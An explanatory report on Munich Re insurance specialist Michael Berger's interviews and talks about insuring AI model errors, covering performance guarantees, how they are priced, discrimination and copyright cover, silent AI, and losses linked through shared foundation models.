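# Michael Berger's interviews and talks on the market for AI insurance

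## Who Michael Berger is and what AI insurance covers

Michael Berger is an insurance specialist who, until at least 2025, led Insure AI, a team at the German reinsurer Munich Re that insures companies against the errors of artificial intelligence (AI) models. A typical customer sells fraud-detection software to online shops. It promises the shops that its model will let through no more than a stated share of fraudulent orders, and if the model lets through more, Munich Re covers the compensation. Berger explained this business in podcasts, trade-press interviews and a conference talk, most of them between 2022 and 2025. *AI Insurance Takes a Step Toward Becoming a Market* (Banham, 2022) reports that Munich Re launched the industry's first AI insurance at the end of 2018, so these appearances cover most of the market's history.

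Berger came to AI from finance. *Michael Berger*, a speaker profile that was online by August 2025, lists a doctorate in finance and a master's in business administration from the Bundeswehr University Munich, a master's in philosophy from Ludwig Maximilian University of Munich, and a master's in information and data science from the University of California, Berkeley. He designed corporate insurance and reinsurance deals for Munich Re in Munich and London, and has lived in Palo Alto, California, since 2016. In *Insuring AI on the factory floor*, a podcast from the engineering company Siemens, Berger told Dewey that his interest in AI came from an earlier interest in how people should make decisions under uncertainty. He studied data science to understand the limits of machine learning, which led to the idea of insuring some of its risks.

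### Reinsurers and primary insurers

An insurer takes a payment, called the premium, and in return promises to pay for a loss if it happens. Underwriting is deciding which risks to accept and on what terms. A reinsurer insures insurance companies. If a storm destroys more houses than a home insurer can comfortably pay for, the reinsurer pays part of the claims.

Munich Re is one of the largest reinsurers, but the group also owns primary insurers, which sell policies straight to customers. It can therefore sell AI cover itself or reinsure other insurers' AI policies. In 2018 other insurers had no AI policies for it to reinsure, so it had to sell its own. In Risk & Insurance's *6 Questions for Munich Re's Michael Berger* (2024), Berger said his team was working through the group's primary insurers and was open to reinsuring others. Mixides (2026) reported in *Mosaic and Munich Re introduce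 AI-specific insurance for developers* that the specialist insurer Mosaic now underwrites and markets a policy based on Munich Re's methods, with up to 15 million euros, US dollars or Canadian dollars of cover. Munich Re supplies the technical analysis and reinsures Mosaic.

Berger's team also took its way of thinking about AI from reinsurance. A primary insurer sets its premiums from a statistical estimate of future claims. Its reinsurer wants to know how far the loss ratio, the share of premiums paid out in claims, is likely to differ from that estimate. In Computer Weekly's *Munich Re sees strong growth in AI insurance*, Berger said that Insure AI applies this idea to new kinds of statistical model. The client's AI model takes the place of the primary insurer's estimate, and Munich Re insures the gap between the model's expected and actual performance. The comparison is fair, though it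 makes new models seem better proven than they are. A car insurer can show its reinsurer decades of claims, while an AI company may have little more than test results.

### Whose loss the insurance pays for

Most business insurance against mistakes is liability insurance, which pays when someone makes a claim against the policyholder. Software companies, for example, usually buy errors and omissions policies, which cover claims that their professional services or products were faulty. Performance cover, the kind that Berger's team developed, can pay even when nobody has made a claim against the policyholder.

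In *AI brings systematic accumulation risk potential towards portfolios* (Willard, 2024), Berger gives the example of a bank that uses AI to extract information from documents. The AI makes too many errors, and employees have to redo the work. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model got 2 entries in 100 wrong in the bank's test but gets 8 in 100 wrong in daily use, and the bank pays for thousands of extra working hours. No customer has sued, so a liability policy would not pay. Quite possibly nobody was careless, and the documents were harder than those in the test. A performance policy with a threshold of 5 errors in 100 would still pay, because the error rate is above the threshold. If a customer later lost money because of a misread document and sued the bank, that claim would fall under liability insurance.

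Berger told Risk & Insurance that this kind of policy can pay for each error or when an error statistic crosses a threshold, "regardless of what the underlying reason is." He argues for this design on the grounds that every AI model works with probabilities and will make some mistakes however well its developers build it. A policy that covered only negligence, a failure to take reasonable care, would leave out these ordinary mistakes. Munich Re's product page, *aiSure*, describes the insurance as suited to errors that are frequent and individually small but expensive in total.

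The bank in the example insures itself, but many of the cases that Munich Re publishes involve a performance guarantee. A company that sells an AI model promises its customers that the error rate will stay below a stated level, and that it will compensate them if it doesn't. Augury, for example, diagnoses faults in industrial machines from vibration and temperature data. Berger explained to Dewey that if Augury's model fails to detect a coming breakdown, Munich Re covers the cost of repairing or replacing the machine. The factory's contractual right to compensation is against Augury, and Munich Re funds the payment. Berger said AI companies buy this cover because they want "to add trust as a feature" and so increase their sales. This helps to explain why start-ups with small balance sheets appear so often among the clients.

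Munich Re has since added liability to the product. In December 2023, according to S&P Global Market Intelligence's *Insurers brace for claims from generative AI surge* (2023), it was still working with clients to extend its cover to copyright infringement and discrimination by generative AI, which produces text or images. It now offers protection against lawsuits over both, according to its product page. Munich Re thus uses "AI insurance" to mean cover for what an AI company owes under its guarantees, what a company using AI loses itself, and what either may have to pay after a lawsuit. Berger's arguments about error rates apply most directly to the first two.

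A company that buys none of this may still have some insurance for AI losses without knowing it. Ordinary policies often neither expressly include nor exclude these losses, a situation insurers call silent AI. Berger discussed the problem in a talk at the National Insurance Conference of Canada, which Urosevic reported in *Insurers brace for 'silent AI' exposures as underwriting methods evolve*. An insurer can end the uncertainty with an exclusion, a clause that removes AI losses from the policy, or with affirmative cover, which expressly includes them.

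### The product since 2018

Munich Re wrote its first AI policy in 2018, for an anti-fraud model. Banham reported that few companies wanted the product at first, and that business picked up only as more firms moved their operations onto software and machine learning became common. Munich Re's first policy for a large language model, the type of AI behind chatbots, followed in 2019, about three years before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Berger mentioned that policy to Computer Weekly but didn't name the client or say what the model did.

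Munich Re's early decision to insure a language model is consistent with its broad definition of AI as any statistical machine-learning method based on data. Its premiums depend on how good and how stable a model is, whatever its type. Berger accordingly described hallucination, the tendency of generative AI to present false statements as fact, as another kind of error, though he conceded that it takes more detailed analysis than the errors of older systems.

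Berger told Risk & Insurance that his team had insured AI errors since 2018, and Munich Re dates its dedicated team to the same year. But Banham wrote in November 2022 that Munich Re formed a dedicated team only in 2021, to expand aiSure and develop further policies. Both accounts can be true if a handful of people wrote the early policies alongside other work. Either way, the work began as a small trial and grew later, and the number of years is a poor guide to how many policies or claims Berger's experience includes.

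By early 2024 half the team worked in the United States and half in Munich. Berger saw the strongest demand in the United States, Europe and Israel, where companies in fraud detection and cybersecurity were building their own models. He also saw some interest from India and Japan. He told the Canadian conference that Munich Re had recruited researchers with doctorates in mathematics and statistics directly from universities, because standard actuarial assumptions did not fit risks such as AI output errors. The published clients now also include a company that values luxury goods as collateral for loans and another that provides earthquake warnings.

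In 2023, Munich Re's aiSure insured companies that develop AI, and its aiSelf insured companies that use it. Munich Re now sells both covers under the name aiSure.

### The record of Berger's appearances

Berger's traceable interviews and talks appear in podcasts and the trade press. The surviving texts vary considerably in how closely they follow his words.

The Siemens podcast is available as a full transcript. It is undated, but Berger introduces himself as head of the Insure AI team, so it probably comes from 2021 or later. Risk & Insurance printed a transcript edited for length and clarity. Computer Weekly published an edited question-and-answer piece, also undated, which was online by mid-June 2024. Several of its answers match the Risk & Insurance interview almost sentence for sentence, including the remarks on copyright, discrimination and growth. Some of that text looks like prepared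 company language, and the two interviews do not independently confirm each other. S&P Global Market Intelligence, Willard and Urosevic wrote articles and chose which remarks to quote.

Berger was a guest four times on *AI in Business*, a podcast from the research and publishing firm Emerj. Only a short description is available for the first episode, from March 2022 (Emerj, 2022). The second has a description (Emerj, 2022) and a longer written summary, Emerj's *Creating Insurance Policies for AI Applications*. The podcast directory entry for the third, *AI Regulation and Risk Management in 2024* (Emerj, 2025), gives a release date of 21 January 2025, although the title suggests an older conversation. Emerj's written summary of that episode has the same title. Emerj's *Global AI Regulations and Their Impact on Industry Leaders* summarizes the fourth, from April 2025. The summaries convey the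 outline of Berger's reasoning well, but they mostly paraphrase him, so they are a poor guide to his exact wording. They also contain errors. The 2022 summary, for example, wrongly places Munich Re's headquarters in Palo Alto and wrongly describes aiSelf as a product for AI vendors.

Berger also appeared in the first two episodes of Munich Re's podcast *AI - Safe and Sound*. Only undated descriptions of them are available. The second features TWAICE, a battery-analytics company that began working with his team in 2022, so the episode dates from that year or later.

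| Date | Outlet | Format | Main subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undated, probably 2021 or later | Dewey (Siemens) | Podcast, full transcript | Insuring AI in industry |
| 15 March 2022 | Emerj | Podcast, description only | Risk in early AI projects |
| 3 May 2022 | Emerj | Podcast, written summary | How a performance guarantee works |
| Undated; second episode 2022 or later | Munich Re | Two podcast episodes, descriptions only | Guarantees; battery analytics |
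| 12 December 2023 | S&P Global Market Intelligence | News article with quotations | Insurance for generative AI |
| 3 March 2024 | Risk & Insurance | Edited transcript | Claims and gaps in cover |
| 21 March 2024 | Willard (Reinsurance News) | Article with long quotations | Gaps in cover and linked losses |
| 2024, by mid-June | Computer Weekly | Edited questions and answers | Assessing AI risk |
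| 21 January 2025 | Emerj | Podcast, written summary | Governance and premiums |
| April 2025 | Emerj | Podcast, written summary | Regulation and shared models |
| 2025 | Urosevic (Insurance Business) | Report of a conference talk | Silent AI and linked losses |

In all these appearances, Berger was describing a product his own team sold. His interviewers asked sensible questions but seldom pressed him for figures, so the appearances provide much better information about how the insurance works than about how well it has done.

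### Who speaks for Munich Re

Berger was the most visible of several people who explained the product in public. Prosiegel, who was underwriting lead for AI risks in North America, presented it to a reinsurance seminar in *Insuring AI* (2023). The podcast Data Science Conversations interviewed Peter Bärnreuther, who had developed insurance for cryptocurrency risks before joining Berger's team.

Berger still appeared as Munich Re's head of AI insurance at the Canadian conference in 2025. The 27 February 2026 announcement of the Mosaic policy gives Michael von Gablenz the title Head of Insure AI. He has the same title in Munich Re's undated interview *Balancing the promise and peril of AI in insurance*, which describes him as having worked on AI risk since 2018. Neither text mentions Berger, and his current role is unclear.

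Von Gablenz also spoke to the Financial Times for a report on insurance for AI that screens US mortgage borrowers, as summarized by Lucas in *AI makes mistakes?*. He said that even the best model will make mistakes and that this "cannot be technically avoided." Berger had used the same phrase in his interview with Risk & Insurance, so the company's basic argument stayed the same when its spokesman changed.

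Another Berger, Andreas, also gives interviews about AI. He is chief executive of the rival reinsurer Swiss Re, and in Swissinfo's *'AI will bring huge productivity improvements'* he talks about using AI to speed up his company's own work.

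## The Emerj and Computer Weekly interviews on how a guarantee is priced

Berger explained the pricing of performance guarantees mainly in his four conversations with Emerj and his interview with Computer Weekly. The published versions include no premiums or formula, but they describe the procedure well enough to show what makes a guarantee cheap or expensive.

The first conversation, from March 2022, covered whether an AI project is worth its risks, a question that comes before insurance. Emerj's *Quantifying AI Risk*, an undated written summary, has the same host and subject as that episode. Berger advised companies to treat an AI project like any other large investment by simulating good and bad outcomes, estimating how likely each one is, and calculating the project's net present value, which is what its future costs and returns are worth today. He also wanted them to ask how much a model's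 predictions vary, as well as how accurate they are on average. A buyer learns less from a model that values a house at $1 million than from one that gives a range of $800,000 to $1.2 million with 90% confidence. Variation matters just as much when Munich Re prices a guarantee.

### From the intended use to the payout

Berger gave his fullest account of the procedure in May 2022. Munich Re and the AI provider first agree on where the model may be used. According to Emerj, Berger said they work out where it "really delivers a robust predictive performance," and the guarantee applies only there. This limit is necessary because an error rate depends on the data as well as the model. For example, a fraud model that works well on shoe orders may do badly on plane ticket orders.

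Munich Re then reviews how the provider collects and labels its data, and how it trains, tests, monitors and retrains the model. Specialists in the client's field take part, such as Munich Re's own cybersecurity experts for a model that predicts malware. Berger also wants the labelling process to stay stable throughout the model's life, because an error is counted whenever the model disagrees with a label. In fraud detection, a label records whether a past order was fraudulent. If the people who label the orders become stricter, the measured error rate can rise even though the model has not changed.

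The next step is to estimate how likely each possible error rate is. Prosiegel's 2023 slides list the evidence for this as stress tests and the variation in performance over time and across subsets of the data. An average alone would not be enough, because a model that gets 5% of cases wrong every month has the same average as one that alternates between 1% and 9%, but only the second would cross a threshold of 7%.

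Berger and his colleagues have published part of their statistical work. In *Distribution-free risk assessment of regression-based machine learning algorithms*, Singh, Sarna and colleagues (2023) estimate the probability that a numerical prediction misses by more than a stated tolerance. In the simplest version, they run the model on cases it was not trained on and count the large misses. If 30 of 999 predictions of battery health miss by more than the tolerance, the formula divides 30 by 1,000 and gives 3%. The method does not assume that errors follow a particular distribution, and they prove that the estimate is, on average, no lower than the true probability. The proof still holds if the mix of inputs changes and the calculation corrects for it, but not if the relation between inputs and outcomes changes.

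In *An In-Depth Examination of Risk Assessment in Multi-Class Classification Algorithms*, Ghandwani, Sarna and colleagues (2024) compare methods for the same task in models that sort cases into categories. Munich Re's *Frequently Asked Questions* refers readers to both papers and adds that the company can price model performance automatically in real time. For a guarantee on a monthly error rate, the insurer also has to know how much the rate varies from month to month.

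Once they have the distribution, Munich Re and the provider set the threshold. A threshold just above the expected error rate makes the guarantee attractive but leads to frequent payouts, while a much higher one is cheap to insure but may not impress anybody.

The last step is to decide how much to pay for a breach. Berger's example was a client whose model finds harmful posts on social media, such as offers of weapons or drugs, and puts the most critical ones at the front of the queue for human moderators. The model saves the moderators work, so if it performs worse than promised, the platform needs more moderators or longer shifts. The guarantee compensates the platform for that extra cost.

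Such an arrangement could tempt someone to exaggerate the model's failures. When Emerj raised this, Berger answered that the payout depends on how far performance falls below the promised level, and that the provider records the model's predictions and can check them against the ground truth, meaning the correct answers.

The first answer helps because a fixed payment of, say, $50,000 for any breach would make one invented error very profitable in a month that ended just under the threshold. When the payout grows with the shortfall, inventing an error earns the platform only the price of one error. Preventing even that depends mostly on the records, which are good evidence when the truth is plain, as when a machine breaks down. But whether a post is harmful is partly a matter of judgment, and if the platform's own moderators make that judgment, the party that receives the compensation also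 helps to decide how many errors there were.

Berger thought the resulting price could change. According to Emerj's description of the episode, the monitoring and pricing of a risk can work almost as a living document, updated as the application changes.

### What makes the premium higher or lower

In the January 2025 episode, Berger said three things affect the premium. The first is the width of the tolerance band, the range of error rates that a business can accept. A factory that uses AI for quality control has to decide how many sound parts it is willing to discard because the model misclassifies them as defective. A wider band lowers the premium because the model is less likely to leave it. The premium also falls when the model's performance is stable, and rises with the size of the financial loss outside the band. He had told Computer Weekly much the same in 2024, saying that Munich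 Re quantifies the probability and severity of underperformance and can do so for a "black box" model, whose inner workings nobody can readily interpret.

Berger compared his product to reinsurance, whose price depends on the same factors. Suppose a home insurer expects to pay out 60% of its premiums in claims, and its reinsurer agrees to pay whatever goes above 80%. The reinsurer pays nothing in an ordinary year. The price of this cover depends on the gap between 60% and 80%, how much the insurer's results vary, and how much money each percentage point represents. An AI guarantee has the same structure, and in both cases the customer bears the expected part of the loss.

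The following example is illustrative, and all its numbers are invented. A model makes 10,000 decisions a month, and each error costs the customer $50. The error rate averages 5%, and the guarantee pays for errors above a threshold of 7%. If *r* is the error rate in a given month, then

payout = $50 × 10,000 × max(0, *r* − 7%).

Each percentage point above the threshold therefore adds $5,000 to the payout, so a month with a 9% error rate produces a payout of $10,000. The errors that month cost the customer $45,000, so it bears the remaining $35,000.

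To find the expected payout, assume that monthly error rates follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. Its standard deviation, σ, measures how widely the rates spread around their average. Let *z* be the distance from the average to the threshold, divided by σ. Then

expected payout = $500,000 × σ × [φ(*z*) − *z*(1 − Φ(*z*))],

where φ(*z*) is the height of the standard bell curve at *z* and Φ(*z*) is the share of the curve below *z*.

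| Average error rate | Threshold | Standard deviation | Chance of a payout in a month | Expected monthly payout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 7% | 1 point | 2.3% | $42 |
| 5% | 7% | 2 points | 15.9% | $833 |
| 5% | 8% | 1 point | 0.1% | $2 |
| 6% | 7% | 1 point | 15.9% | $417 |

Doubling the cost of each error would only double the expected payout, whereas doubling the standard deviation multiplies it by about twenty. This is why Berger emphasizes stability so much. The last row shows that if a small mistake in testing puts the average at 5% when it is really 6%, the guarantee costs ten times as much as the insurer thought. An actual premium would have to include a margin for such mistakes, as well as expenses and profit.

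A standard deviation of 1 point is also large for this model. If every decision had an independent 5% chance of being wrong, luck alone would give its monthly error rate a standard deviation of only about 0.2 points. Larger swings have to come from something that affects many decisions together, such as drift. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which compares the public descriptions of 26 insurance products and exclusions, describes drift as the main risk that aiSure addresses. But for a model that makes only 500 decisions a month, luck alone would produce a standard deviation of about 1 point.

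The bell curve is the weakest part of the example. Singh and colleagues warn that such assumptions often fail in practice, and when they simulated a strong change in the input data, the methods that did not correct for it understated the risk. Berger gave Emerj a more dramatic case in April 2025, saying that error rates on certain tasks rose from below 5% to over 90% after a 2023 update to OpenAI's GPT-4. In the example above, a month with a 90% error rate is practically impossible under the bell curve, but it would produce a payout of $415,000, almost 10,000 times the expected $42.

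Munich Re's 2024 white paper, *Insuring Generative AI*, describes three ways to insure applications built on another company's foundation model. Munich Re can pause the guarantee when it expects or detects a significant decline in the foundation model's performance, or it can adjust the threshold or the fee. These measures make the risk much easier to insure, but they also weaken the guarantee, because a customer may lose cover during the update that worries it most.

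Berger advised companies to prefer smaller models built for one task, because they can more easily test them and measure their error rates. He also suggested using different foundation models within a company, even if one is slightly weaker, so that a single flaw does less damage. His colleagues' paper *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Sarna and Lin, 2025) supports the second suggestion. It found substantial correlations between the errors of different models, particularly when they shared algorithms, training data or foundation models.

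A payout of $50 per error also assumes that all errors cost about the same. Bertsimas (2021), in *Algorithmic Insurance*, argues that the same flaw can cause very different losses in different settings, and that the size of the worst losses depends partly on the score at which users set a model to flag a case. A fraud model's error rate might stay at 5% while the orders it misjudges become more expensive. If the average error cost $150 instead of $50, the customer's monthly loss would rise from $25,000 to $75,000, and the guarantee would pay nothing.

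Berger considers the premium useful information in its own right because it puts a price on a model's risk. Two models with an average error rate of 5% look equally good in a simple accuracy test. But if the standard deviations of their error rates are 1 and 2 percentage points, insuring the less stable model at a threshold of 7% costs about $790 more a month before any margin. A company can include that sum in its investment calculation or choose the steadier model. His successor, von Gablenz, has called premiums a "soft regulation" signal of quality, according to Munich Re's *Generating content with AI*. The signal is only as reliable as the tests used to set the premium. Even so, *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) also recommends pricing from performance tests for AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, because loss data go out of date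 too quickly.

### Discrimination as an error rate

Berger told Computer Weekly that his team turns the risk of discrimination into an "error ratio," the AI's error relative to some measure of fairness. He told Risk & Insurance that they do this so Munich Re can use its existing underwriting and pricing tools.

Suppose an employer uses AI to screen job applications. The employer and Munich Re might choose as their measure the gap between the shares of men and women the model accepts, and set a threshold of 10 percentage points. Like an error rate, this gap has an average and a standard deviation, and the policy pays when the gap exceeds the threshold. The white paper also describes choosing a measure and then a threshold.

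Choosing the measure of fairness is difficult. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of the men and 30 of the women meet the requirements. A model that makes no mistakes accepts exactly those 80 people. It treats qualified men and women alike, yet it accepts 50% of the men and 30% of the women, a gap of 20 points. To close the gap, it would have to reject qualified men or accept unqualified women. The model is therefore perfect by one measure of fairness but breaches the policy by another. Munich Re acknowledges in the white paper that such measures can exclude one another, and an employer cannot determine from statistics which of them it ought to satisfy.

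Berger has also worked on a different weakness. *Counterfactually Fair Conformal Prediction* (Guldogan, Sarna and colleagues, 2025), which he co-wrote, points out that a method can treat two groups equally overall and still give biased recommendations to particular people. The paper also cites experiments suggesting that some group rules may increase unequal outcomes.

Their alternative applies to models that give a set of plausible answers, such as a range for a student's test score. The method rates each possible answer twice, once for the student as she is and once for how her data would look if she were male. It combines the two ratings before selecting the answers that belong in the range, so the range is the same for either sex. The guarantee of equal treatment depends on knowing how sex affects the rest of the student's data, which is rarely easy to establish.

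A court may not accept any of these measures. According to the white paper, a lawsuit can succeed even when the model performs well on the agreed one. A policy that paid only when the measure crossed its threshold would then pay nothing, so Munich Re has good reason to offer liability cover as well. Lawsuits are also hard to price per error. Munich Re mentions a tutoring company that paid $365,000 in a 2023 settlement with the US agency that enforces employment discrimination law, and a class action could cost far more. Berger told Emerj in April 2025 that human discrimination had perhaps been rarer, or at least not systematic, while a biased model could affect many people at several companies. Translating discrimination into an error rate therefore works better for monitoring a model than for predicting what its discrimination will cost.

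### EU rules and US lawsuits

The April 2025 episode is the main source for Berger's views on regulation, but it covers them only in general terms. Emerj says the conversation covered the risk-based framework of the EU's AI Act, but its longer written summary attributes no opinion to him on any particular obligation in the law. The summary does report a broad comparison between the EU, which sets rules before harm occurs, and the United States, where court cases often establish what companies must do. Companies that operate in both places have more compliance work as a result, though Berger thought this also made them think more clearly about their risks. The summary's figure of 40 million euros for the largest fines is out of date and comes from Emerj's introduction, not from Berger.

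He was more definite about who should pay for errors. In a Canadian case, an airline's chatbot invented a discount policy, a passenger relied on it, and the airline refused to honour it. The airline was held liable even though it had not built the model. Berger welcomed such rulings because they make it clear which risks businesses carry. He argued that responsibility should fall mainly on the companies that adopt AI, and potentially on its developers, rather than on the people affected by its mistakes. There is a good case for this, since a passenger can neither test nor replace the chatbot. The position also suits Munich Re, whose customers are the adopters and developers that would need insurance against this liability.

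## The 2024 interviews and the 2025 conference talk on claims, gaps and linked losses

In a February 2024 interview, which Risk & Insurance published the next month, Berger described two situations that had led to claims under Munich Re's AI policies. In one, a model that detected financial fraud happened to receive more difficult examples than its training data had contained, and its performance dropped. In the other, the relation between a model's inputs and the correct outputs changed. The client's monitoring and retraining did not pick up the change fast enough, and restoring the model's performance took a couple of months. The client lost money in the meantime because it was using the model to make decisions automatically.

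Harder cases can produce a claim, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a fraud model misjudges 2% of easy orders and 32% of hard ones. If 10% of orders are hard, its overall error rate is 5%. In a month when 20% are hard, the rate rises to 8%, and a guarantee with a 7% threshold pays out.

The share of hard orders among 10,000 independent orders would almost never double by chance, because its standard deviation is only 0.3 percentage points. The claim Berger described therefore probably involved few decisions, a threshold close to the expected error rate, or hard cases that arrived in clusters. For example, a gang of fraudsters might place hundreds of similar orders in a week. This would be bad luck if the gang then stopped, but data drift if other fraudsters copied it.

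Munich Re doesn't have to determine whether bad luck or drift was responsible before paying, because the cover applies whatever the cause. The cause still matters for the price, because drift lasts until somebody repairs the model, while bad luck usually passes by itself. In the earlier pricing example, a month with a 9% error rate produced a payout of $10,000, so three months of drift at that level would cost $30,000.

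Berger added that Munich Re hadn't really seen an AI loss caused by a data science team's mistake. This supports his case for insurance that pays even when no one was negligent, but it is weak evidence that such mistakes are rare. In the drift case, the client's monitoring was too slow, which another engineer might well call a mistake. Munich Re also rejects companies with poor testing, so the most careless teams seldom become policyholders. Berger did not say how many claims there had been.

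### What ordinary policies leave out

In an article of 21 March 2024, Willard reported that Berger saw two gaps in ordinary insurance. One is a company's own economic loss, like that of the bank whose employees had to redo the AI's work. The other is discrimination, for example by an AI that sets credit card limits.

Munich Re's *Mind the Gap* (2024), a white paper from Berger's team on AI liability in the United States, contains the policy analysis behind this. It examines the event that triggers a policy, the losses the insurer agrees to cover, and the exclusions. Any of these terms can leave an AI loss uncovered.

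One of its examples is a bank that values houses with AI instead of hiring outside appraisers. If the AI values a house at $400,000 when it is worth $340,000, and the borrower defaults, the bank could lose $60,000. If a negligent appraiser had made the same error, the bank could have claimed against the appraiser, whose professional indemnity insurance would have paid. With AI, the bank has no appraiser to claim against, and its own ordinary policies do not cover the loss.

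Cyber and technology errors and omissions policies cover some purely financial losses, but they require a "failure" of a technology product or service. Munich Re interprets "failure" as mistakes so severe or frequent that using the AI becomes pointless. A self-driving car that cannot find its lane in the rain would probably qualify, but a usually reliable chatbot that occasionally hallucinates probably would not. If that reading is correct, improving a model can make its remaining errors harder to insure under these policies.

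Berger told Willard that discrimination in setting credit limits "would not be covered under other insurance policies." His team's white paper gives a more cautious and better description. General liability, cyber and technology errors and omissions policies exclude discrimination, but employment practices liability insurance covers it in hiring and promotion, and some of these policies also cover claims by outsiders such as customers. Munich Re calls the risk underinsured because most companies that use or sell AI do not have such a policy as standard.

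Existing insurance policies already cover many AI losses. If an AI that controls a chemical process causes a fire, property insurance would probably pay for the building, general liability insurance for injured bystanders, and workers' compensation for injured employees. Coverage for copyright claims is less certain. In another of the white paper's examples, a plumber asks an image generator for a mascot, gets a picture resembling Super Mario and paints it on his car, and Nintendo sues him. His general liability policy might cover an inadvertent infringement in advertising, but small businesses often have low limits for this coverage.

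Munich Re sells insurance for the gaps it identifies, so it has an interest in finding them. But it acknowledges that brokers and another insurer reached contradictory conclusions, and its finding that ordinary policies would pay for most physical harm does not help it sell its own product.

Berger suggested to Willard that the industry might create one bundled product that makes clear which AI liabilities it covers. A practical reason for this is that, as Leung and colleagues point out, people can describe the same AI loss as a cyber incident, a technology error or a professional failure, and each description leads to a different policy. If a company has several insurers, each could argue that another should pay.

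A bundle would still leave some boundaries between policies. Berger had told Risk & Insurance that if a cyberattack shuts down a model, the resulting loss belongs under cyber insurance. Unless ordinary policies excluded AI, a bundle would also overlap with them, and a policyholder might claim for one event under several policies. The bundle would make the cover clearer for the customer but put more of the losses from a single AI failure with one insurer.

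### The conditions for cover

Berger told Willard that Munich Re will not insure a model unless the client's tests are good enough to estimate how often the model makes errors. For generative AI this requires a narrow task, because a single error rate for everything the model does would mean very little. In *Insuring Generative AI*, Munich Re notes that GPT-4 scored in the 99th percentile on the verbal part of a graduate admissions test but could not solve complex problems in programming contests.

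Munich Re therefore wants the developer to specify one task, restrict the topics or format of the questions, and define beforehand what counts as a false or harmful answer. The test cases must cover the whole range of permitted questions or at least a representative sample of them. Where the data are too sensitive for such tests, as in medicine, continuous testing with human feedback may replace them. A chatbot that answers questions about a shop's return policy could meet these conditions much more easily than a general assistant.

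The condition for covering copyright infringement is stricter. Berger said Munich Re can cover it if the developer uses statistical techniques that modify the model and make it possible to estimate with high confidence how likely the model is to produce something similar to a protected work. One such technique, near access-freeness, limits how much more likely the model is to produce a given output than a model trained without the protected work.

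Suppose a model that has never seen a certain cartoon character would draw a close copy by coincidence once in a million images. If the technique keeps the actual model within eight times that probability, the model will draw a close copy at most eight times in a million, a risk an insurer can price. The technique only works if the developer controls how the model learns, which a company building on someone else's foundation model often cannot do.

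For those models, Munich Re proposes generating a representative sample of outputs and counting how many are too similar to protected works. Its researchers have also studied how to reduce that number by changing the instructions a model receives. In *Copyright Infringement Risk Reduction via Chain-of-Thought and Task Instruction Prompting*, Sarna, Li and von Gablenz (2025) measured how closely generated images resembled a copyrighted image and how well they matched the user's request. The second measure is needed because a model can avoid copying by drawing something the user didn't ask for.

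*Safer Prompts* (2025) describes a similar experiment with 75 images for each of 67 prompts. 41.4% of the images exceeded a similarity score that the researchers treated as high risk, and the best prompting method reduced this to 9.6%. Customers who type different prompts will get a different rate.

A similarity score also differs from the legal standard for infringement. In the white paper, Munich Re says it and the client must agree on a definition of infringement narrower than the law's. A court could find infringement where the agreed score shows none, and a US court can award up to $150,000 for wilful infringement of a single work. For this reason, Munich Re planned to start with performance-based cover and extend it to full liability as court decisions clarified the law.

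### Silent AI and silent cyber

Berger discussed the insurers' side of the problem at the National Insurance Conference of Canada on 18 September 2025. The programme lists him as one of five speakers in a session on whether underwriters were ready for AI-powered threats (NICC, 2025). Urosevic reported that he told the audience insurers now had to ask how much AI risk their existing products covered and how much they wanted to cover. He compared this to the earlier problem of silent cyber.

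Silent cyber means losses from cyberattacks under policies that insurers wrote without cyberattacks in mind. Leung and colleagues trace concern about it to NotPetya, malware that disabled companies' computers around the world in 2017. Property insurers that had based their premiums on fires and storms could face claims for a computer attack. The Lloyd's insurance market in London then required insurers to state whether property policies covered or excluded cyber losses. Munich Re argues in *Mind the Gap* that such exclusions accelerated sales of separate cyber insurance, and it expects the same to happen with AI.

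The comparison captures the insurer's problem, which is that it may have promised to pay for something it never priced. It is less useful as a guide to the solution, because a cyberattack is usually a distinct event, while AI may be the cause of a loss, the tool someone used to cause it, the product that failed or merely part of the background. In the chemical plant example, if a property insurer excluded every loss connected with AI, the owner could lose coverage for the fire because a computer model had adjusted a valve. A policy that pays when the model's error rate crosses a threshold might not pay for a new building.

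Munich Re's *Mind the Gap* said insurers had not yet started to exclude AI expressly. Later, at the 2025 conference, Berger described exclusions in US liability policies as one of the market's two main responses, alongside dedicated AI cover.

### When one failure affects many policies

Berger was particularly concerned about aggregation risk. Many companies build their applications on the same few foundation models, so an error in one model may appear in all the applications built on it. He had made the same point to Willard about copyright, saying that a company that builds on a foundation model inherits any tendency the model has to copy protected works.

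An insurer that sells 100 policies, each with a 2% chance of a claim in a year, should expect an average of two claims a year, whether or not the losses are linked. If the losses are independent, the standard deviation is 1.4 claims, and the insurer will have five or fewer claims in more than 98 years out of 100. If they are perfectly linked, the standard deviation is 14, and the insurer will have no claims in 98 years out of 100 and 100 claims in each of the other two.

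Real policies lie somewhere between these extremes. If *n* is the number of policies, *p* the chance of a claim on each and *ρ* the correlation between any two of them, then

standard deviation = √(*n* × *p* × (1 − *p*) × [1 + (*n* − 1) × *ρ*]).

| Correlation between any two policies | Standard deviation with 100 policies (2 claims expected) | Standard deviation with 10,000 policies (200 claims expected) |
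|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.4 | 14 |
| 0.1 | 4.6 | 443 |
| 1 | 14 | 1,400 |

When policies are independent, selling more of them makes the insurer safer, because the standard deviation of the number of claims falls from 70% of the expected number to 7%. With a correlation of only 0.1, selling more of the same policy helps very little, and the standard deviation is still more than twice the expected number at 10,000 policies.

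Urosevic reports Berger as saying that the law of large numbers, the principle that averages become more predictable as cases accumulate, does not hold for risks such as AI output errors. That is too broad, because the principle fails when errors have a common cause but holds when they are independent, including across the thousands of separate decisions that a single model makes. Prosiegel's slides for Munich Re (2023) describe an insured model as a portfolio of predictions that can diversify as well as accumulate.

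Berger compared the problem to natural catastrophes and cyberattacks. A reinsurer can balance hurricanes in Florida against earthquakes in Japan because they seldom happen together. In *AI-related systemic risks a challenge for insurance industry*, Si (2026) argues that spreading business across regions and industries does not work the same way for AI, because organizations everywhere use functionally identical systems. A faulty update could reach a bank in Toronto and a factory in Munich on the same day.

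Leung and colleagues found no public insurance product that covers this kind of aggregation across insurers. In their assessment, dependence on a few foundation models fails three of their six tests of insurability: losses are not independent, the maximum loss has no clear limit, and the premium may be unaffordable. But they rate drift as insurable on all six, including independence, which seems too generous for Munich Re's portfolio. Fraud detection is one of the company's main markets, and a new fraud tactic could hurt several clients in the same month even if they had built their models separately.

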